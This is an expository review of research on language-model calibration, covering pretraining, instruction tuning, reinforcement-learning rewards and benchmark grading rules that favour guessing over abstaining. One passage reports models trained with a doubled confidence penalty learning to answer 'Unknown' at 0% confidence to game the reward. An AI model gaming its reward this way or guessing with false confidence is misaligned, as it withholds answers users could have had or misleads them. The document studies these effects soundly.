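In pretraining, a model predicts each token in a huge amount of text from the tokens before it, with the log score as its penalty. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that minimising this penalty also minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the text and the model's probabilities. If "Paris" follows a phrase 70% of the time, the expected penalty is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a 70% chance.

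This calibrates the model to what people write, which isn't always true. If 70% of writers repeat a popular myth, a perfectly trained model assigns the myth a 70% probability. In multiple-choice exams, what people write is mostly true, because the letter printed after "Answer:" is usually correct. That may be why Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their largest pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that the finished model, after post-training, was less so.

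Good probabilities for single tokens also don't guarantee good probabilities for whole answers. During pretraining a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own, so small errors can build on each other. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this by comparing how uncertain the model is about the next token as it writes (its entropy per token) with how uncertain it ought to be (its log score per token on human text). If the model's divergence from the true distribution is ε, the gap at token t can be as large as ε + √(εt), so it can keep growing as the text gets longer.

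The gap grew in base models (models with pretraining only) of up to about 70 billion parameters, and on prose the larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the text derails whenever the language model produces a token it saw only once in training. The chance of producing such a token falls with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1), where α measures how steeply word frequencies drop from common words to rare ones. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words. For computer code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. They measured similar exponents, about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

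Entropy calibration concerns the variety of a model's text, not whether its answers are right. The base models had too much entropy, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Instruction tuning lowered their entropy but worsened their log score on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, usually in the format of a chat. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models before and after it: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all tested on MMLU with token probabilities as confidence. The researchers also tested the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. These are the averages over the six models:

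| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

In the study, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 points and Brier score by 6.5 points. In relative terms, ECE tripled and the Brier score rose by about 42%. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, ECE by 2.7 and Brier score by 1.5.

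The study says that both error measures cover all four answer options, but its figures are more consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. With the chat template, the smaller Gemma model has an accuracy of 58% and a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options couldn't exceed about 0.36 if their probabilities add up to at most 100%. If only the chosen answer were scored, a model that gave nearly 100% to every answer it chose would score 0.42.

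If the scores do cover only the chosen answers, each model's uncertainty term can be calculated from its accuracy, and its Brier skill score from that term and its Brier score. The skill score was between 0.21 and 0.36 for the six base models. Instruction tuning without the template lowered it for all six and made it negative for three. Those three would have had better Brier scores if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer. The ECE and Brier score alone don't show how much of the drop came from miscalibration and how much from weaker discrimination.

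The result also held when the researchers asked the models about each option in turn, using P(True), percentages and verbal hedges, instead of reading token probabilities. In all 18 combinations of model and method, the instruction-tuned version without the template had a higher ECE than the base model. The template's effect was less consistent with these methods, and it lowered the ECE of P(True) for three of the six models.

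"Instruction-tuned" covers everything a developer did after pretraining, so we can't tell from the comparison which step harmed calibration. One possible cause is the reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which responses people prefer and then use to grade the language model's responses. The study cites evidence that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

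### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes doubt

Many developers now finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem and earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's information gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model answers A on a share x of its attempts, its expected reward is

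0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

When the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being correct, answering A on 60% of attempts scores 0.52 on average, while answering A every time scores 0.60. Under the log score, however, the best probability to give A is 60%, and giving it 100% risks an infinite penalty.

Always answering A maximizes the expected number of right answers. But a tester who measures confidence by token probability or by agreement among samples will then find confidence near 100%, even though A has only a 60% chance of being right.

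Most of the experiments described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight responses are right, the average is 0.75. After dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives each right response a score of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The scores reach zero only when all eight responses earn the same reward, so GRPO keeps pushing the model to be right more than six times in eight, even if the problem is hard.

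*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof of this tendency. Expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses gives the same expected reward, so the paper overstates its result when it says that every optimum has the first form. Still, the reward never discourages certainty unless developers add a separate term to preserve variety.

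Certainty does no harm on problems the model has really learned to solve, but it can do harm on unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues argue that a small change to a question will usually leave a near-certain response near-certain, even if the change makes a different answer right.

The reward, like an accuracy score, does not depend on the percentages a model states. Any miscalibration the model had before training can therefore persist, and the percentages may drift as a side effect of other changes. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an error.

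### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Three studies tested models before and after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged its results over five mathematics tests. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on material from seven tests, on subjects including trivia, common sense and arithmetic, and then ran those tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty, and also tested both copies on subjects they hadn't trained on. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

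| Model and test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven tests | Token probability | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
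| The same copy, six other tests | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Stated | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| The same copy, five other tests | Stated | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

On questions similar to the training problems, ECE fell every time, but the gains in accuracy alone could explain that. After training on HotpotQA, for example, the model was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate and 100% confidence in every answer would get the same two scores.

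On other subjects, ECE rose for both copies. The copy trained on HotpotQA had almost the same accuracy on those subjects as before, so accuracy can't have hidden or caused the change. The copy trained on mathematics gained nearly 5 points of accuracy on them while its ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49, so its calibration got worse as its accuracy improved. Both increases in ECE are modest, and the base model was already badly overconfident.

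Discrimination fell in six of the seven rows. The percentages stated by Qwen2.5-7B had little to lose, since the base model ranked its answers barely better than chance. The fall for Qwen3-8B's token probabilities matters more because they had been useful before. Ma and colleagues also averaged the gap over only those groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy. For token probabilities it widened from 0.312 to 0.362, but for stated percentages it shrank from 0.426 to 0.363. (The formula they print could never exceed the ECE, so they must have weighted the groups in some other way.)

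In Xie and colleagues' experiment, discrimination stayed flat and the ECE fell slightly after reinforcement learning. These results are milder than their claim that the training degraded the reliability of confidence. Their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only the effect of additional training.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers under the log score, improved both calibration and discrimination. The same starting model, with the same training data, reached an accuracy of 82.0%, an AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. Its accuracy was slightly higher than with reinforcement learning. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model practised judging itself under a proper scoring rule. Imitating correct answers without such questions might not help as much.

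This difference matters when a system acts on a model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so the operator could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

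*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using three sizes of Qwen3 on two tests of everyday and scientific knowledge and two of content moderation. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was 80.1% before training, 83.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 86.0% after reinforcement learning. The corresponding ECEs were 0.182, 0.063 and 0.133. After reinforcement learning the models were wrong 14.0% of the time, so their ECE was close to the 0.140 they would get if they were certain of every answer. The researchers likewise attribute most of the fall in ECE after reinforcement learning to the rise in accuracy.

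The models trained with reinforcement learning also wrote out their reasoning before answering, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning gave only the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original models to see whether any reasoning led to a well-calibrated final token. They concluded that the answer is already settled in the reasoning and the final token only extracts it, so there are no calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A token probability measured after the reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound. Their remedy, which adjusts that token's probability directly during training, cut the ECE by up to 9 points while keeping the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

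### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

The evidence is more favourable for models that reason at length before stating their confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same four underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test.

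Two of the tests ask for plain facts, and reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them. On one, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy can't explain its better ECE and AUROC. In other pairs, the reasoning model improved mainly on ECE. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had a much lower ECE than the non-reasoning version (0.042 against 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769). The non-reasoning version put more than 80% of its answers in the confidence groups around 85% and 95%.

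To find out why, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, but the non-reasoning models' did not. Removing the passages in which a model tried alternatives or rechecked its steps made calibration worse. Non-reasoning models improved when the prompt contained examples of such passages, which suggests that the text itself contributes to better calibration, regardless of the training that produced it.

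QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are different models, but the main tables report identical figures for them in all 16 places, so one set is probably a copying error. The other four reasoning models still support the conclusion.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model on five question sets. They found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

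This finding conflicts with the first less directly than it seems to, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning twin and still be overconfident. Confidence on wrong answers can also mislead as a measure when accuracy changes, since extra reasoning may correct the easier mistakes and leave the harder ones. It is still unclear why calibration improved during reasoning in one study and got worse with more reasoning in the other. The studies used different models and questions, and stopping a model early isn't the same as asking it to think less. The accuracy-matched comparisons discussed earlier also reversed many rankings of thinking and non-thinking modes.

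Mei and colleagues then gave each model its own reasoning and asked it to look for flaws before rating the answer again. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also report that longer reasoning leads to overconfidence, but they measured how models judge the evidence for other people's claims. The models read statements from the reports of the UN's climate panel and guessed whether the panel's scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to each. As Gemini 2.5 Flash got a larger thinking budget, it rated the statements as more certain, but its guesses didn't improve beyond a modest budget. A model that overrates the evidence for other people's claims needn't overrate its own answers.

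### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Developers don't have to accept the loss, because they can put confidence into the reward. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence c after each answer and gave it the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

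p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With accurately stated confidence, a 60% answer earns 0.36 on average and a 10% answer earns 0.01. As shown earlier, the Brier penalty alone would favour the 10% answer.

The next table compares the right-or-wrong reward with the combined reward, in that order, on the same tests as before.

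| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Six other tests | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Five other tests | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly differed on the trained subjects, but calibration and discrimination both improved greatly. On new subjects, the combined reward had mixed effects on accuracy, and calibration was still poor, with an ECE above 0.2.

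Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked these models to discuss their uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model with the ordinary reward, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion.

They also trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of the model trained with the ordinary reward. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on mathematics, where the model's own percentages were no better than chance. The answers and reasoning evidently still contained clues about which answers were right. Ma and colleagues' classifier reached only 0.575, and they concluded that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internals. But their classifier used only statistics about the tokens, whereas the other was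 a full language model.

A large confidence penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If a developer doubles the penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Adding the ordinary log score to the reward instead raises the break-even point to about 65%.

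Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with the doubled penalty on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy was lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, at 53% instead of 63% on the easy questions, 23% instead of 43% on the medium ones and 10% instead of 21% on the hard ones. It fell to about zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, but it also loses correct answers that the model could have given with low confidence.

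Training with the single penalty gave accuracy within about two points of that from the right-or-wrong reward at every level of difficulty on all four question sets. Accuracy was slightly lower in nine of the ten comparisons, so the penalty may reduce it a little. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfident models. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but using such a reward doesn't guarantee successful training. Training with one such reward cut accuracy on the easier problems of a mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

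Ma and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy with the combined reward, which averaged 56.5% on their five mathematics tests, against 60.4% for the ordinary reward. But the 60.4% comes from a model that didn't have to state its confidence. When it did have to, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than a point above the combined reward's. The combined reward did better on three of the tests and worse on the two years of AIME, the hardest of the five, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on one year's problems and from 28.3% to 24.1% on the other's.

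They attribute the tradeoff to a conflict between two updates. Training can make an overconfident model less confident by making its most confident responses rarer, but those responses are also the most likely to be right. The argument concerns the direction of a single training step, so it is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated. The conflict suggests, however, that training may have trouble reaching such a model.

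Their solution is to apply the reward for a right answer only to the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration only to the confidence that follows. The target for that confidence combines the correctness of the response with the share of right answers among all samples for the same problem, which is a steadier signal. With the rewards separated, average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with the ordinary reward, and the ECE was 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

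All these methods depend on the model trying out different confidence values. Reinforcement learning can favour only what a model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out, so a model that always says 95% or 100% gives it few alternatives to favour. Long answers are harder still, because one response may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. According to *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward for the whole response is then a weak and brittle signal. Its method instead uses another model to correct the confidence attached to each claim without changing the claims, and trains the original model to prefer the corrected version.

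## How grading rules decide whether a model guesses or abstains

Most benchmarks grade finished models by the same right-or-wrong rule that developers use as a reward in reinforcement learning. An abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If a model guesses the birthdays of 10,000 people it knows nothing about by picking dates at random, it will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will rank above a model that abstained on all of them on an accuracy leaderboard.

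Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to everything else, including abstentions, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answers are correct. They argue that this is why hallucinations (plausible false statements) persist in finished models.

### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

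To make abstaining worthwhile, a tester has to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. An error costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) At t = 0 errors cost nothing, and the score is just the number of right answers.

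Now suppose that the older and newer models from the worked example answer whenever their stated confidence is above t and abstain otherwise. These are their total points on the 1,000 questions:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 240 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 80 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −400 |

At t = 0.5, the older model answers only the 400 questions on which it states 80% confidence, and scores 320 − 80 = 240 points. The newer model answers every question and scores 800 − 200 = 600. At t = 0.9, the older model abstains on every question. The newer model still answers the 800 questions on which it states 95% confidence, but it gets 120 of them wrong and scores 680 − 1,080 = −400.

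The newer model scores higher at every threshold below 0.85, the true success rate of its more confident answers. The older model scores higher only between 0.85 and 0.95, and above that both models abstain on everything. The older model's lead comes entirely from the newer one's miscalibration. If the newer model's stated confidence matched its true success rates of 85% and 60%, it too would abstain at t = 0.9, and it wouldn't score below the older model at any threshold. Its resolution would still be much lower than the older model's, but its extra right answers would more than compensate.

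### Why some facts leave a model guessing

Grading can encourage guessing only if there are things a model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining guarantees this, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are false ones drawn at random from all E plausible falsehoods. A language model can serve as a classifier on this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

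generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates above 1/E and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

Both kinds of classifier error imply that the model will write falsehoods. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will produce it that often. If the classifier rejects true statements, the training distribution puts some probability on statements the model rates as unlikely. A calibrated model gives those statements the same total probability as the training distribution does. The true ones among them can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest falls on false ones.

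Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small. Birthdays also have no pattern to learn, so the classifier does badly on people it has never seen. A result of Alan Turing's gives a way to estimate how many it has never seen. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

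The theorem behind this estimate subtracts correction terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this lower bound.

"Calibrated" here means that a model's probabilities match the frequencies of the training text, not that it states accurate percentages. The bound applies to pretrained models, and a finished model can avoid it by abstaining. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text very badly. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of error. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted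 correctly. Reasoning can fix a counting error, but it can't provide a fact missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

### What the main benchmarks reward

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage developers from doing so. They examined ten, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the software test SWE-bench and the expert exam Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, so an abstention could earn some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes accept a wrong answer.

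The survey is small, and some developers have since used other rules. In 2026, Anthropic used a net score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT that March.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much accuracy can leave out.

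| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, among questions answered | 24% | 46% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. If each error carries a penalty of λ points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ, so the newer model leads once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point, the scores are −51 and −4, and a model that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0.

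The comparison shows how little weight errors have in the usual ranking, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess. That causal claim rests on the proof that guessing raises expected scores and on the survey, and neither measures how strongly leaderboards influence developers. Any such influence didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a model that was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA and abstained far more. OpenAI and the preprint both conclude that a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh hundreds of accuracy tests, so the main benchmarks need new grading rules.

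### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers add a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and state it in the prompt. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious to make a model, and different models would do best at different penalties. Stating the penalty would let one model adjust to each threshold and do best at all of them. In what the preprint calls behavioural calibration, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold t and abstains when it is below. A tester can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

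The same four researchers developed the proposal in an article that *Nature* published on 28 May 2026 (volume 653, page 1047). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the article's rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. This score equals t plus (1 − t) times the penalty score, so at any one threshold both versions favour the same decisions and rank models in the same order. The new version's prompt states a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors.

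Kalai calls grading with stated rules an "open rubric" and grading without them a closed one. According to Horokh and Rizzo, his team tried both on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To test a simple way of reducing hallucinations, they ran each model twice on a question, returned the first answer if the same model judged that the two agreed, and otherwise returned "I don't know". This reduced both hallucinations and accuracy. The modified models had worse net scores than the originals under the closed rubric and better ones under the open rubric.

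All four models also abstained more when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, but not enough. Moon reports that at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored lower than a policy of always abstaining.

### Who sets the penalty?

A wrong birthday is harmless in small talk but could be dangerous in a hospital that uses birthdays to match patients with treatments. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the user. But they argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if it is chosen arbitrarily or at random. That makes the test fair to the models, but it doesn't show which model is better. In the worked example, the newer model would rank first at t = 0.5 and the older model would rank first at t = 0.9.

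A tester who doesn't want to choose one threshold can average the score over all of them. The tester first multiplies the score at each threshold t by (1 − t), so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention still earns 0. At t = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The factor is the same for all three outcomes, so it doesn't affect when answering scores better on average than abstaining. It also limits the loss from a wrong answer to at most 1 point. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this rescaled score.

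A model that follows the rule gives an answer of confidence c at every threshold below c and abstains at every threshold above it. If t is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the answer earns on average

- ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2 if it is right
- −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2 if it is wrong

With z as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results equal [z − (c − z)²]/2. The second term in the brackets is the Brier penalty, so over all the questions

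average score = (accuracy − Brier score)/2

This is half the combined reward with which Damani and colleagues trained models to be both accurate and calibrated.

Under the formula, a model that always answered when it was right and always abstained when it was wrong would average half its accuracy. A real model loses half its Brier score from that average by answering when it should have abstained, or the reverse. The newer model earns 0.400 − 0.083 = 0.317, and the older one earns 0.250 − 0.095 = 0.155. Accuracy accounts for 0.150 of the 0.162 difference. A model can't gain by answering "banana" to every question with 0% confidence, because it would average zero, the same as a model that always abstains.

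A tester who averages scores across thresholds still has to choose a penalty by deciding how much each threshold counts. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of threshold scores like these, which statisticians have known since the 1960s. Each threshold can stand for a user's ratio of cost to loss, which is how Weijs and colleagues interpret the Brier score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

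Which of two models ranks higher depends on how much errors harm the people who use them. The newer model's average score is twice the older model's, but a user who needs 90% confidence would be worse off following its stated percentages. That user gains nothing from the older model either, since it never answers at that threshold. A table of scores at several thresholds would show both facts, which a single average would hide.

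### Whether models act on stated penalties

These calculations assume that a model answers exactly when its stated confidence is above t, which real models mostly don't do. An early test, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), stated the points in the prompt, such as 1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. In Moon's summary, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices didn't maximise their score. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

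Other tests found that models responded almost not at all to stated penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, asked 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, and told them a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 99%.

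Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rates changed much. The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions to answer or abstain with decisions made by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models they list. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

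Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. But all ten scores were negative, so always abstaining would have done better. The models' stated confidence was far too high, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, so even a correct rule for when to abstain couldn't do well.

In a November 2026 study, Moon separates a model's general willingness to abstain from its response to the threshold. The study covers 12 checkpoints (versions saved from three stages of training) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were short and factual, and the prompts used the wording from Kalai's team, in which an abstention earns t. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

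| Average abstention rate | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Stated rule and the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed behaviour far more than the threshold, which had little effect. With the rule alone, abstention even fell as the threshold rose. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the checkpoint, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify. A tester who tried only t = 0.75 with the added line would have seen 91% abstention and might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

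Moon also showed models their own answers, stated the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Lacking a good estimate of their own accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the models' failure to follow the rule. Among eight other open models, two with 14 billion parameters did much better on this task, but their abstention rate on real questions still rose by only about 3 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

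The frontier models in the *Nature* article responded more than this, and more than the models Mohamadi and colleagues tested. The questions may be one reason, since SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, while the other tests include many problems that models can reason through. The wording may matter too. Moon cites I-CALM, a study by Zong and colleagues, in which a reward for abstaining affected models' decisions far more than a penalty for errors did. Moon thinks that whether abstaining is rewarded at all matters more than the size of the reward.

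Developers can also train a model to follow stated thresholds, though the first attempts failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold t for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The trained model refused at about the same rate at every threshold, and refused too often even at t = 0, where abstaining can never help.

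*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, the training method described earlier. Because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a group with only right and wrong answers gets the same scores whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

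To stop the largest penalties from dominating training, He and colleagues gradually moved to the score multiplied by (1 − t), which removes the division. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but 81% is still well short of the 90% stated in the prompt.

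### Too much abstention, and too little

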